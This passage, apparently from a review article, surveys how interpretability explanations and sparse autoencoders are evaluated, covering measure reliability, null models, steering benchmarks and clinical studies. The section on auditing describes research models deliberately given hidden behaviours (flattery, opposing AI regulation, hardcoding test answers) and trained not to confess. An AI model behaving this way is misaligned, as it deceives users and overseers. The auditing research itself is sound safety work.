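This looks like the over-optimism that Madsen and colleagues feared, although the figures aren't fully comparable. The language models' averages also cover explanations from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3. The language models could decline to predict, whereas people had to guess, so some of the models' larger gain may come from a greater willingness to answer. Comparing individual answers avoids some of these problems, but the result isn't reassuring either, because the language model gave the same answer as people on about 60% of the questions that people answered.

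Explanations affected people's confidence much more than their accuracy. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose by only two percentage points, which could be chance. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. A test that uses only simulators can't detect this effect on people. However, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used GPT-5-mini as the simulator and found that rewriting explanations more fluently did not necessarily make them more useful, so simulators' scores do not simply reflect good prose.

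Checking ConSim's ranking directly with people would be fairly cheap. At the $50 that Colin and colleagues paid per method and task, testing its six methods and a group without explanations on all four datasets would cost $1,400, or somewhat more because reading a review takes longer than looking at a photograph. Groups of 30 people would probably be too small to detect a difference between matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders, but they might be large enough to show whether people, too, predict a classifier worse with principal components than with no explanation.

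## Testing the measures themselves

Measures of faithfulness or readability need to be tested before they are used to compare explanations. CEBaB and LIBERTy ranked the same kinds of explanation method in opposite orders, and when Kumar and Ahuja randomised an exact explanation, the random version scored better than the original on one measure.

Psychologists have a similar problem because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They ask whether a test is reliable (it gives the same result when repeated) and valid (it tracks the property they want to measure). Counting the letters in a concept's name is reliable, but it isn't a valid measure of faithfulness. Researchers usually check reliability first, since a score that is mostly noise can't track anything.

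### Borrowing from psychological testing

Li and colleagues made the main attempt to apply this theory to concept explanations. They took 100 single neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder directions from the middle of Pythia-70M and computed a range of measures for each. For the seven faithfulness measures, they either nudged the activations along a concept's direction or removed the concept from them, then recorded how much the output changed. Their readability measures compare the words that activate a concept, for instance by how often those words occur together. They also included the usual automated score, in which a language model names the concept and predicts its activations.

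In test theory, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences:

reliability = variance of the true scores / variance of the observed scores

Nobody can observe the true scores, so researchers estimate this share indirectly. One way is to compute the measure twice for every concept and correlate the results. Another is to compute it on separate parts of the data and check whether the parts agree, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. With J parts,

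α = J/(J − 1) × (variance of the totals − sum of the variances of the parts) / variance of the totals

The next table uses invented faithfulness scores for three concepts on two parts of a text collection.

| Concept | Part 1 | Part 2, if consistent | Part 2, if inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Hooves | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Grass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| α | | 1.00 | 0.67 |

When a measure is inconsistent, the order of stripes and hooves depends on which texts the researcher happened to use. Li and colleagues required at least 0.9 on both checks, a standard they took from a psychometrics textbook, and four measures fell short. The automated score failed when repeated, probably because language models choose their words partly at random. The other measures passed that check easily, but this is weak evidence of their quality, since a fixed formula applied twice to the same text always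 gives the same answer.

Three measures failed the check across ten batches of text: a faithfulness measure based on how a small nudge changes the model's training loss, and the two readability measures based on words occurring together. One of these readability measures ranked the direction for compass points 172nd out of 200, whereas a measure based on word embeddings ranked it first. A short passage tends to mention only one compass point, so "north" and "west" seldom occur together even though their meanings are related.

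A measure that is too noisy to pass this check on ten batches may pass on a hundred. The automated score failed the check, but it did well on validity: its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.67, almost the same as the 0.70 for the best measure that passed. It may therefore be good enough for comparing large groups of concepts, even if a single score means little.

Human ratings need checking too. Li and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure agreement among the three people who rated the concepts. For two raters, τ is the share of concept pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The values ranged from 0.73 to 0.79, so, ignoring ties, any two raters agreed on the order of roughly 87% to 90% of pairs. The 0.9 standard doesn't apply to these values, because τ is a different statistic.

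### What the correlations say about validity

Readability measures can be compared with people's ratings, but faithfulness has no such reference. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the faithfulness measures agree with one another and differ from readability measures.

The seven faithfulness measures had an average correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.5. This means that two of them typically disagree about which of two concepts is more faithful in a quarter of cases, which is a lot for measures of supposedly the same property. Measures that change the activations or score the output in the same way agree more than the rest, so some of the agreement comes from shared methods. All seven work by changing the activations, and if this puts the network in an unnatural state, they could agree and still all be wrong.

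The correlations between faithfulness and readability measures were between 0.0 and 0.3, as one would hope if the two properties are distinct. A readable concept is therefore at best slightly more likely than an unreadable one to score well on faithfulness, so neither property can be used as a proxy for the other.

It is less clear that the faithfulness measures capture faithfulness at all. Li and colleagues count a concept as more faithful the more the network's output changes when they alter the concept. By that standard, a concept that hardly affects the output is unfaithful, even if the explanation correctly reports that it hardly matters. Their measures are closer to measuring a concept's importance than an explanation's accuracy.

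Most of the results also come from one layer of a model with 70 million parameters. Li and colleagues found similar correlations at two other layers and in GPT-2 small, but that model has only 124 million parameters, so the results may not hold for today's far larger models. Cost was one obstacle to testing more, as the automated score alone cost about $1 per concept, and they computed it for only 200.

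### Stable averages and unstable scores

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of automated scores, also found them unreliable. It scored about 250 autoencoder directions per experiment in two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Its statistic, like reliability, gives the share of variation due to stable differences between directions. The results below are for the larger model, Apertus-8B.

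| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Simulation is the usual score based on predicted activations. In detection, a language model picks out the passages that activate the direction, and in fuzzing, it judges whether marked words fit the explanation. Rewording hardly changes simulation and detection scores, as one would hope. But a direction's simulation score on one random draw of examples barely predicts its score on another draw from the same texts.

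Average scores can be stable even when the ranking of individual directions is not. In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, mean detection scores on four text collections stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but the ten best-scoring directions on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found similarly stable averages. Five repeats of an automated score on one autoencoder had a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The average may therefore be repeatable enough to compare two autoencoders, but the individual scores are a poor guide to which directions to study.

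However, low reliability does not always mean that a measure is noisy. If all the directions were about equally readable, even a precise measure would have low reliability, because there would be few real differences to detect. Some differences between text collections may also be real. For example, a direction for program code should do badly on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that the instability persists between two collections of general web text, where specialisation is unlikely to explain it.

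### Making a correct explanation worse

One way to test validity is to start with a correct explanation, damage it and see whether the score falls. Oikarinen and colleagues did this for 18 formulas that compare a neuron's activations with the inputs that fit its name. They damaged the correct names in two ways:

- **Missing labels.** They removed the label from a random half of the inputs that fit the name. This imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats.
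- **Extra labels.** They added the label to random inputs until twice as many fit the name. This imitates a name that is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds to dogs.

A formula passed if its score fell noticeably for over 90% of neurons, both in real networks and in simulations where the neuron matched the concept perfectly. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, the F1-score and overlap. People who see only the activating inputs and judge whether a name fits are in effect using a formula whose score did not fall for any neuron when extra labels were added.

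Most failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the five zebra photographs in a collection of 10,000. The name "zebra" has an accuracy of 100% and an overlap of 1. A broader name that also fits five other photographs has an overlap of only 5/10 = 0.5, but its accuracy is still 99.95% because it correctly excludes the remaining 9,990 photographs. Directions in a sparse autoencoder are designed to be active rarely, so the choice of formula matters a great deal for them.

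Correlation passes the test on a random sample of inputs but fails when half the sample consists of the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, a common shortcut in automated scoring. With that sample, adding extra labels lowered the score for only 60% of real neurons. For a neuron that responds to zebras, the random half will rarely contain other animals, so few inputs can show that the name "animal" is too broad.

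Oikarinen and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. A neuron in a classifier's last layer that stands for "zebra" should match that name better than any other name. They used each formula to score every pairing of neurons and names, then measured how well it ranked the correct pairings above the rest, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88, but only 0.66 on the biased sample. They describe their damage tests as a minimum requirement. Last-layer neurons are also unusually easy to name, because training assigned each of them a class.

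### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Researchers can also test a measure by damaging the network instead of the explanation. A null model is a deliberately random or untrained version of a model or method. A score meant to show what a network has learned should be lower for a network that has learned nothing.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. One version had the parameters from before training. In others, random numbers of similar size replaced the trained parameters. A language model then described 100 directions from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

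In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores were further apart in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that automated scores differed between a trained one-layer network and a random one. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores fell almost to chance, so the test can give a low score when there is nothing to describe.

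Random networks may score well because they preserve some of the structure of language. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions from a large set, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths, most of which are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps their strengths, so an autoencoder can still find a direction that is active whenever the word "zebra" appears. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which seemed to make the activations even sparser in small experiments. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main result.

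Automated scores can reasonably be defended as measures of human groundedness, because a direction for the word "zebra" is readable whether or not the network has learned anything, and a readability measure should therefore score it highly. This defence does not support citing a high score as evidence that an autoencoder has found what a network learned, which is how researchers often use the scores.

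Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activation was spread over different words. In random networks, most directions responded to one word or a few, whereas in trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the directions became more abstract. The automated scores did not reflect this difference, but Heap and colleagues don't claim that trained and random networks contain the same things.

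*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) addresses this problem with a narrower null model. It keeps the trained network and compares the directions chosen for a concept with the same number of random directions from the same layers. If altering the chosen directions changes the output more than altering the random ones, it is probably because the chosen directions match the concept.

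### Features that are known in advance

Researchers who generate the activations themselves know exactly which features an autoencoder should find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations with 100 units from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They then trained four designs of autoencoder, telling each the correct number of directions and how many should be active. The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained:

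explained variance = 1 − average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − mean of x‖²

Here x is the original list of activations and x̂ is the rebuilt one. In the more realistic version of the data, a few features were common and most were rare. The autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of directions active for every example, recovered 43%.

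The figures are low partly because most features were rare. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an autoencoder that found only those would capture much of what it had to reconstruct. But this doesn't explain the results on the simpler version of the data, where every feature was equally common. There, BatchTopK, one of the three designs that did badly, explained about two thirds of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

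Chanin tested other measures on synthetic data with 16,384 known features, using 35 trained autoencoders and a perfect one built from the true directions. One measure, Spurious Correlation Removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as data in which all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the directions most associated with gender. At the standard setting, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the trained ones. With 500 directions removed, the scores had a correlation of −0.64 with true quality, so better autoencoders tended to score worse.

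Sparse probing did much better. It measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect a concept from a few of the autoencoder's directions. When the classifier used 16 directions on tasks that combined several features, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 or higher with the autoencoder's true quality. But on single features, its accuracy was above 99% for nearly every trained autoencoder, so it hardly distinguished good autoencoders from mediocre ones. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability scores this way, because artificial features have no words to describe them.

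### Autoencoders that are partly random

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which one part stayed random. The main results seem to cast doubt on the measures, because the best partly random versions scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing (0.73 against 0.72).

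In the editing test, a researcher copies some of the strengths for "Tokyo" into the activations for "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts unchanged.

The headline figures, for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, come from different baselines. No single baseline matched full training on every measure.

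| What stayed random | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fully trained) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| The directions, but free to move a little | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| The pattern of activity of each direction | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

One objection is that these baselines still learn. An autoencoder with random directions can still learn when each direction should be active. Probing uses only that activity, so the score of 0.69 is not very surprising. The baseline that matched full training on editing can also adjust its directions, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

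Korznikov and colleagues argue that this leaves almost no room to learn. They calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. But this concerns an exact match, and a partial match is easy. If w is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it, then

v = 0.8w + 0.6u

has length one and satisfies the constraint. If u is a true feature, v has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows 0.31. At that limit, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, but the directions could still learn something.

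Other evidence suggests that training adds something. Across three layers in two models, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three runs of each version. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) started another algorithm from the directions of a trained TopK autoencoder on synthetic data. These directions initially scored 0.87 for matching the true features, compared with 0.30 for random directions.

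The editing test is more informative at layer 12 than at the other two layers. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it preserves the other facts but doesn't change the targeted ones. At the other two layers, fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so it means little that random ones came close. At layer 12, trained directions scored 0.72 and fully random ones 0.55, a clear difference that is not visible in the headline comparison.

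Despite these objections, there is still good reason not to take a high score at face value. Probing reached 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing, even when each direction's pattern of activity was random apart from a learned threshold. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of directions, some will match almost any concept by chance. About 30% of the directions in this baseline also scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. The gap of 0.03 in the main probing result is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary for a reliable difference between two single runs, in tests of another autoencoder at the same layer of the same model.

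Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure. A probing score of 0.72 alone is weak evidence of learned features, but a consistent lead over all three baselines would be better.

### Scoring without the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, applied the idea of a null model to the marked passages used in fuzzing. In passages that activate a direction, the software used by the website Neuronpedia marks only the words with fairly strong activations. In other passages, it marks more words, matching the number that have any activation in a typical activating passage. In stored results for GPT-2 small, activating passages averaged 1.9 marks and the others averaged 3.6.

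A rule that only counts the marks can therefore answer most questions without the explanation. Its accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of passage, was 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanations. The rule had to be given the number of marks in the non-activating passages, but a version that inferred this from the unlabelled passages still got 90.2% on 500 new directions, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

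This problem doesn't show that the language models used the clue or that published rankings of autoencoders are wrong. The language models would have scored higher if they had fully used the clue, and Chen found no sign that they followed the number of marks. Repeating the test with different texts or explanations, as van der Ben and colleagues did, would not reveal the problem, because the clue is there every time.

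Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the score of every simple rule that ignores the explanation, and falls to the level of those rules when the explanation is replaced with one for another direction. In a simulation test on ordinary text, without the clues, a commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it was given the right explanation, and 0.01 when it was given a wrong one. The explanations clearly helped, although a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in the activations.

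## Whether explanations help with a real task

Because measures of faithfulness and readability are hard to validate, some researchers prefer to ask whether explanations help people do a task. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, an online post about sparse autoencoders, argues that unless a method measurably improves performance on a useful real-world task, it isn't clear that research on it is making progress. On this view, an explanation is good if, for example, park rangers who count zebras in photographs make fewer mistakes with it than without it, and nobody needs to settle whether a direction stands for stripes.

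Doshi-Velez and Kim had made a similar case for application-grounded tests, in which the intended users do the real task. They admitted that such a test is hard to run, but it "directly tests the objective" of the system. Because one successful test reveals little about the next application, they also proposed a way to learn from many tests.

### A table of tasks and methods

In an application-grounded test, experts do either the whole task or a shortened part of it. Experts are easier to recruit for the shortened version. Explanations made by people serve as the baseline. Suppose rangers identify 80% of animals correctly with the classifier's answer alone, 84% when they also see its explanation, and 90% when a colleague explains the answer instead. The classifier's explanation then adds four of the ten percentage points that a good explanation could add.

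Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined collecting such results in a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One cell might record how well a small decision tree helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. With enough cells filled in, a factorisation like those used to recommend films could describe each task i and each method j by a short list of numbers, chosen so that

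result(i, j) ≈ uᵢ · vⱼ

In the simplest case, each list contains one number. The next table gives invented gains in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Heat map | List of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing melanoma | 1 | 3 |
| Counting zebras | 2 | ? |

If the tasks are given the values 1 and 2 and the methods 1 and 3, their products match the three known cells and predict a gain of 2 × 3 = 6 points in the empty one. Researchers would then have to work out what the values stand for. Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed that tasks differ in how much time and expertise the user has, and that methods differ in the number and kind of units in their explanations. The table would also show which proxies to trust. A faithfulness score is a good proxy for a task if it ranks the methods in the same order as the gains in that task's row.

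Nobody seems to have built this table with people doing the tasks. Every cell requires an experiment with experts, and existing experiments are hard to combine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The studies differed too much to combine statistically, and few compared different kinds of explanation in the same clinical setting. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* lists several studies that recruited clinicians but tested only one kind of explanation.

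Most researchers don't test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people.

The true share is probably higher, because the search covered phrases like "user test" and "user interview" but not the common term "user study". An earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences found a share of one in five. But Suh and colleagues counted any study with people, and participants in many of the 128 papers only answered questions like whether they found the output explainable, so tests on a real task must be rarer.

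### Dermatologists and melanoma

Two experiments tested concept explanations on doctors telling melanomas from harmless moles. The system names features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and marks where they are. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), clinicians diagnosed images first without AI, then with the system's diagnosis, then with its explanation as well. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) left out the phase without AI. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on melanomas and on moles.

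| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 116 | 76 |
| Accuracy without AI | 66.2% | – |
| Accuracy with the diagnosis | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy with the diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Doctors who improved with explanations | 52 | 34 |
| Doctors who got worse with explanations | 34 | 20 |

The gain from explanations could easily be chance in 2024 (p = 0.34) but was statistically significant in 2025 (p = 0.013). Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. In 2025, the doctors only had to diagnose, not rate their confidence and trust. The classifier was also more accurate, and it showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them.

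The 2025 result is encouraging but not conclusive, because every doctor saw the images first with the plain diagnosis and later with the explanation, so practice may account for part of the gain. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but people can get better at a task without remembering the examples. Neither experiment included explanations made by people, although 14 dermatologists had annotated 3,611 images to train and test the 2024 system.

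The two systems also differ in how their explanations relate to their diagnoses. The 2024 system diagnoses a melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, so the features it lists are its reasons for the diagnosis. The 2025 system produces the diagnosis and the features as separate outputs, so it could diagnose a melanoma for some other reason and still list grey patterns. Explanations significantly improved accuracy only with the 2025 system, although there is less reason to think its explanations are faithful.

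This illustrates how an unfaithful explanation could help, though too much else changed between the experiments to show that faithfulness is unimportant. A label pointing to a grey pattern gives useful information about the skin to a doctor who overlooked it, even if the classifier did not use that pattern in its diagnosis. To test whether the benefit depends on explaining the classifier, researchers could show some doctors features detected by an unrelated system. If those doctors did just as well as doctors shown the classifier's explanations, it would not.

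### Sparse autoencoders against simple rivals

Sparse autoencoders have done worse in practical tests. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of steering a language model, which means making it bring a given concept into its answers. This tests a practical use of concept directions, but not on people, since another language model scores the answers. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and writing fluently (f), and the overall score is

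3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma models. They also used the AUC to measure how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
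| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting is therefore the better way to make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The table also shows that detection is a bad proxy for steering. Choosing the autoencoder's directions with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score. The linear classifier was among the best at detection but the worst of these methods at steering. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted their table to reveal this kind of fact.

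Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because developers train language models to follow prompts, which makes prompting a very strong baseline, and because the existing labels for the autoencoders' directions were poor. They instead matched directions to the tags that people put on their online forum posts, such as "baseball", and chose a steering strength for each direction. With tags from several of the forums, steering worked nearly as well as a standard fine-tuning method, but still less well than prompting.

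They kept only the best matches, up to 50 at a time, so their result shows that some directions do what their labels describe, but not that an autoencoder has a good direction for whatever concept a user needs. They regard steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, where it can confirm that a label is right.

Simple methods have also matched or beaten sparse autoencoders at detection. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Partly for this reason, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders seemed promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data,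 but that simpler methods achieved similar results.

A defender can reply that autoencoders are attractive mainly because they can find concepts nobody thought to look for, and that an audit for unknown behaviour tests this ability better.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams, some using sparse autoencoders, looked for an objective that researchers had planted in a language model. Three teams found it. Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the search.

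In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

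With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful addition was a tool that generates many varied openings and has the model continue them as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. In one case, they raised the number of runs in which the agent found the model's opposition to AI regulation from 1 to 8 out of 16, but the agent found it in 15 runs with the text-continuation tool.

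The results, broken down by behaviour and tool, are the closest thing yet to the table that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, although with an agent in place of people. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools using a proxy for usefulness, which was whether the output was informative about the planted behaviour, but tools that did well on this proxy did not always help the agent.

One of the models was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found a relevant clue in the form of directions for the input and output formats of programming competitions. But the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. A true explanation can therefore fail to help because its user doesn't know what to do with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026,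 and a stronger model might have followed the clue.

A tool's benefit also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. For models taught through documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five kinds of tool that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the same tools than with chat alone.

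Results in medicine also vary. Din and colleagues found only four studies that tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency doctors did not change their diagnoses when they saw an AI's predictions with heat maps. In another, diagnoses improved significantly across three centres.

### What usefulness can settle

Whether an explanation helps with a task therefore doesn't show whether it is true, and a result on one task may not hold for the next. Supporters of application-grounded tests can accept this and still argue that only these tests measure whether explanations serve their purpose. Doctors want to miss fewer melanomas, and a faithful explanation is hard to justify if it doesn't help anyone do anything.

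This reply is convincing when the purpose of an explanation is to help people do the task better. If labels on skin images reliably help doctors find melanomas, it matters little whether the classifier used the same features. But people also want explanations to help them decide whether to rely on a model at all, for instance at a new hospital or for patients with darker skin. An explanation that misidentifies the features the classifier used can improve doctors' diagnoses on familiar images and still mislead them about whether to rely on the classifier elsewhere.

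The right test for this purpose is an audit of a model with a known fault, scored by how many people find the fault. A false explanation would usually mislead them, so an explanation is much less likely to be useful without being faithful than it is in ordinary diagnosis. Researchers can also include cases where the model is wrong and measure whether explanations help people notice. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, explanations increased doctors' trust in the system by about 18%, and doctors agreed with its wrong diagnoses 67.9% of the time, compared with 63.0% without explanations. The difference in agreement could be due to chance, but explanations that helped doctors notice errors would have lowered the rate.

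Only six of the 51 studies in Din and colleagues' review explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice. Two found that they did, and both used explanations designed for that purpose, such as by presenting the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Two others found harm. In one of those, clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases the AI got wrong.

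## The same difficulty in other kinds of explanation

People who audit a model can also use explanations that involve no concepts, such as heat maps, edited examples and written reasons. Madsen and colleagues reviewed ten kinds of explanation for language models and found that some are easy to check against the model, while others have no accepted test of faithfulness. They differ mainly in what they imply about the model and whether running the model can confirm it. The table compares six kinds for a classifier that has labelled the review "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as positive.

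| Explanation | Claim about the model | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Replacing "best" with "finest" makes it wrong | Run it on the new review |
| Influential example | It would have predicted differently without a certain training review | Retrain it without that review |
| Importance scores | "Best" mattered most | Remove words, though researchers disagree on how |
| Counterfactual | Replacing "best" with "worst" changes the prediction | Run it on the new review, which may reveal little |
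| Reason in words | It said "positive" because unpredictable comedies are funny | None |
| Concept explanation | It responded to praise | Change the praise, after deciding what counts as praise |

### Claims that running the model can settle

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that causes a wrong prediction. In an invented example from the survey, replacing "best" with "finest" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.91 to 0.30. Madsen and colleagues say a researcher only has to check that the prediction changes while the correct answer stays the same.

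How the researcher found the change doesn't matter. HotFlip, one search method, uses gradients to estimate how much swapping one word for another would increase the model's loss L, which measures its error:

change in loss ≈ ∂L/∂x(new word) − ∂L/∂x(old word)

This estimate can be badly wrong, but an error only wastes time, because running the model exposes any swap that fails. Human judgement is needed only to decide whether the new review still means the same thing. HotFlip approximates that judgement by allowing only swaps between words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

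The claim is easy to check partly because it is narrow. One successful swap doesn't show that the model mishandles "finest" everywhere. Researchers can test that broader claim too, by making the same swap in many reviews and counting how often the prediction changes.

Influential examples are training examples that a prediction depended on. Retraining the model without an example would show its influence, but doing this for every example takes too much computation, so researchers estimate the influence. To test the estimates, they mislabel 10% of the training data and check whether the method finds the mislabeled examples, which should have unusually large influence. Madsen and colleagues consider this an appropriate test, but point out that it measures each example's influence on itself, whereas someone investigating a strange prediction wants to know how other examples influenced it.

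### Importance scores for words and pixels

An importance score rates how much a word or pixel mattered to a prediction, but "mattered" can mean several things. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. LIME, a popular method, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. Madsen and colleagues found little consensus on which scores are faithful or how to measure this. They add that the scores can't be checked against correct ones, because anyone who knew the correct scores would not need the explanation.

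Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For a set of words that an explanation picks out as important, two of the measures are:

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(only those words)

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without those words)

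Here p is the probability of the predicted class. An explanation counts as faithful if its sufficiency score is low and its comprehensiveness score is high. Suppose a classifier gives the review "dull, tedious and barely funny" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and two explanations each highlight one word. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Word | p with only this word | p without this word | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
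|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| barely | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

"Dull" is better by sufficiency because it is nearly enough on its own. "Barely" is better by comprehensiveness, since without it the review calls the film funny, whereas "tedious" can make up for the loss of "dull". The third measure, infidelity, tests the sizes of the scores:

infidelity = average of (predicted change in output − actual change)²

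If "dull" and "tedious" each have a score of 0.02, deleting both should lower the probability by 0.04. If it falls by 0.30, the squared error is 0.26², or about 0.07.

None of these results is a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of important words is ambiguous, because it can mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words would be enough to produce it. On this view, the measures test different claims, and a better experiment can't show which measure is right.

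In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) scored 13 explanation methods on models that process scanned documents, using eight datasets and 17 measures of various properties. Five of the faithfulness measures ranked the methods in similar orders. A sixth had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with those five, and a seventh correlated only weakly with one of them. Infidelity and a measure called monotonicity did not correlate with the rest.

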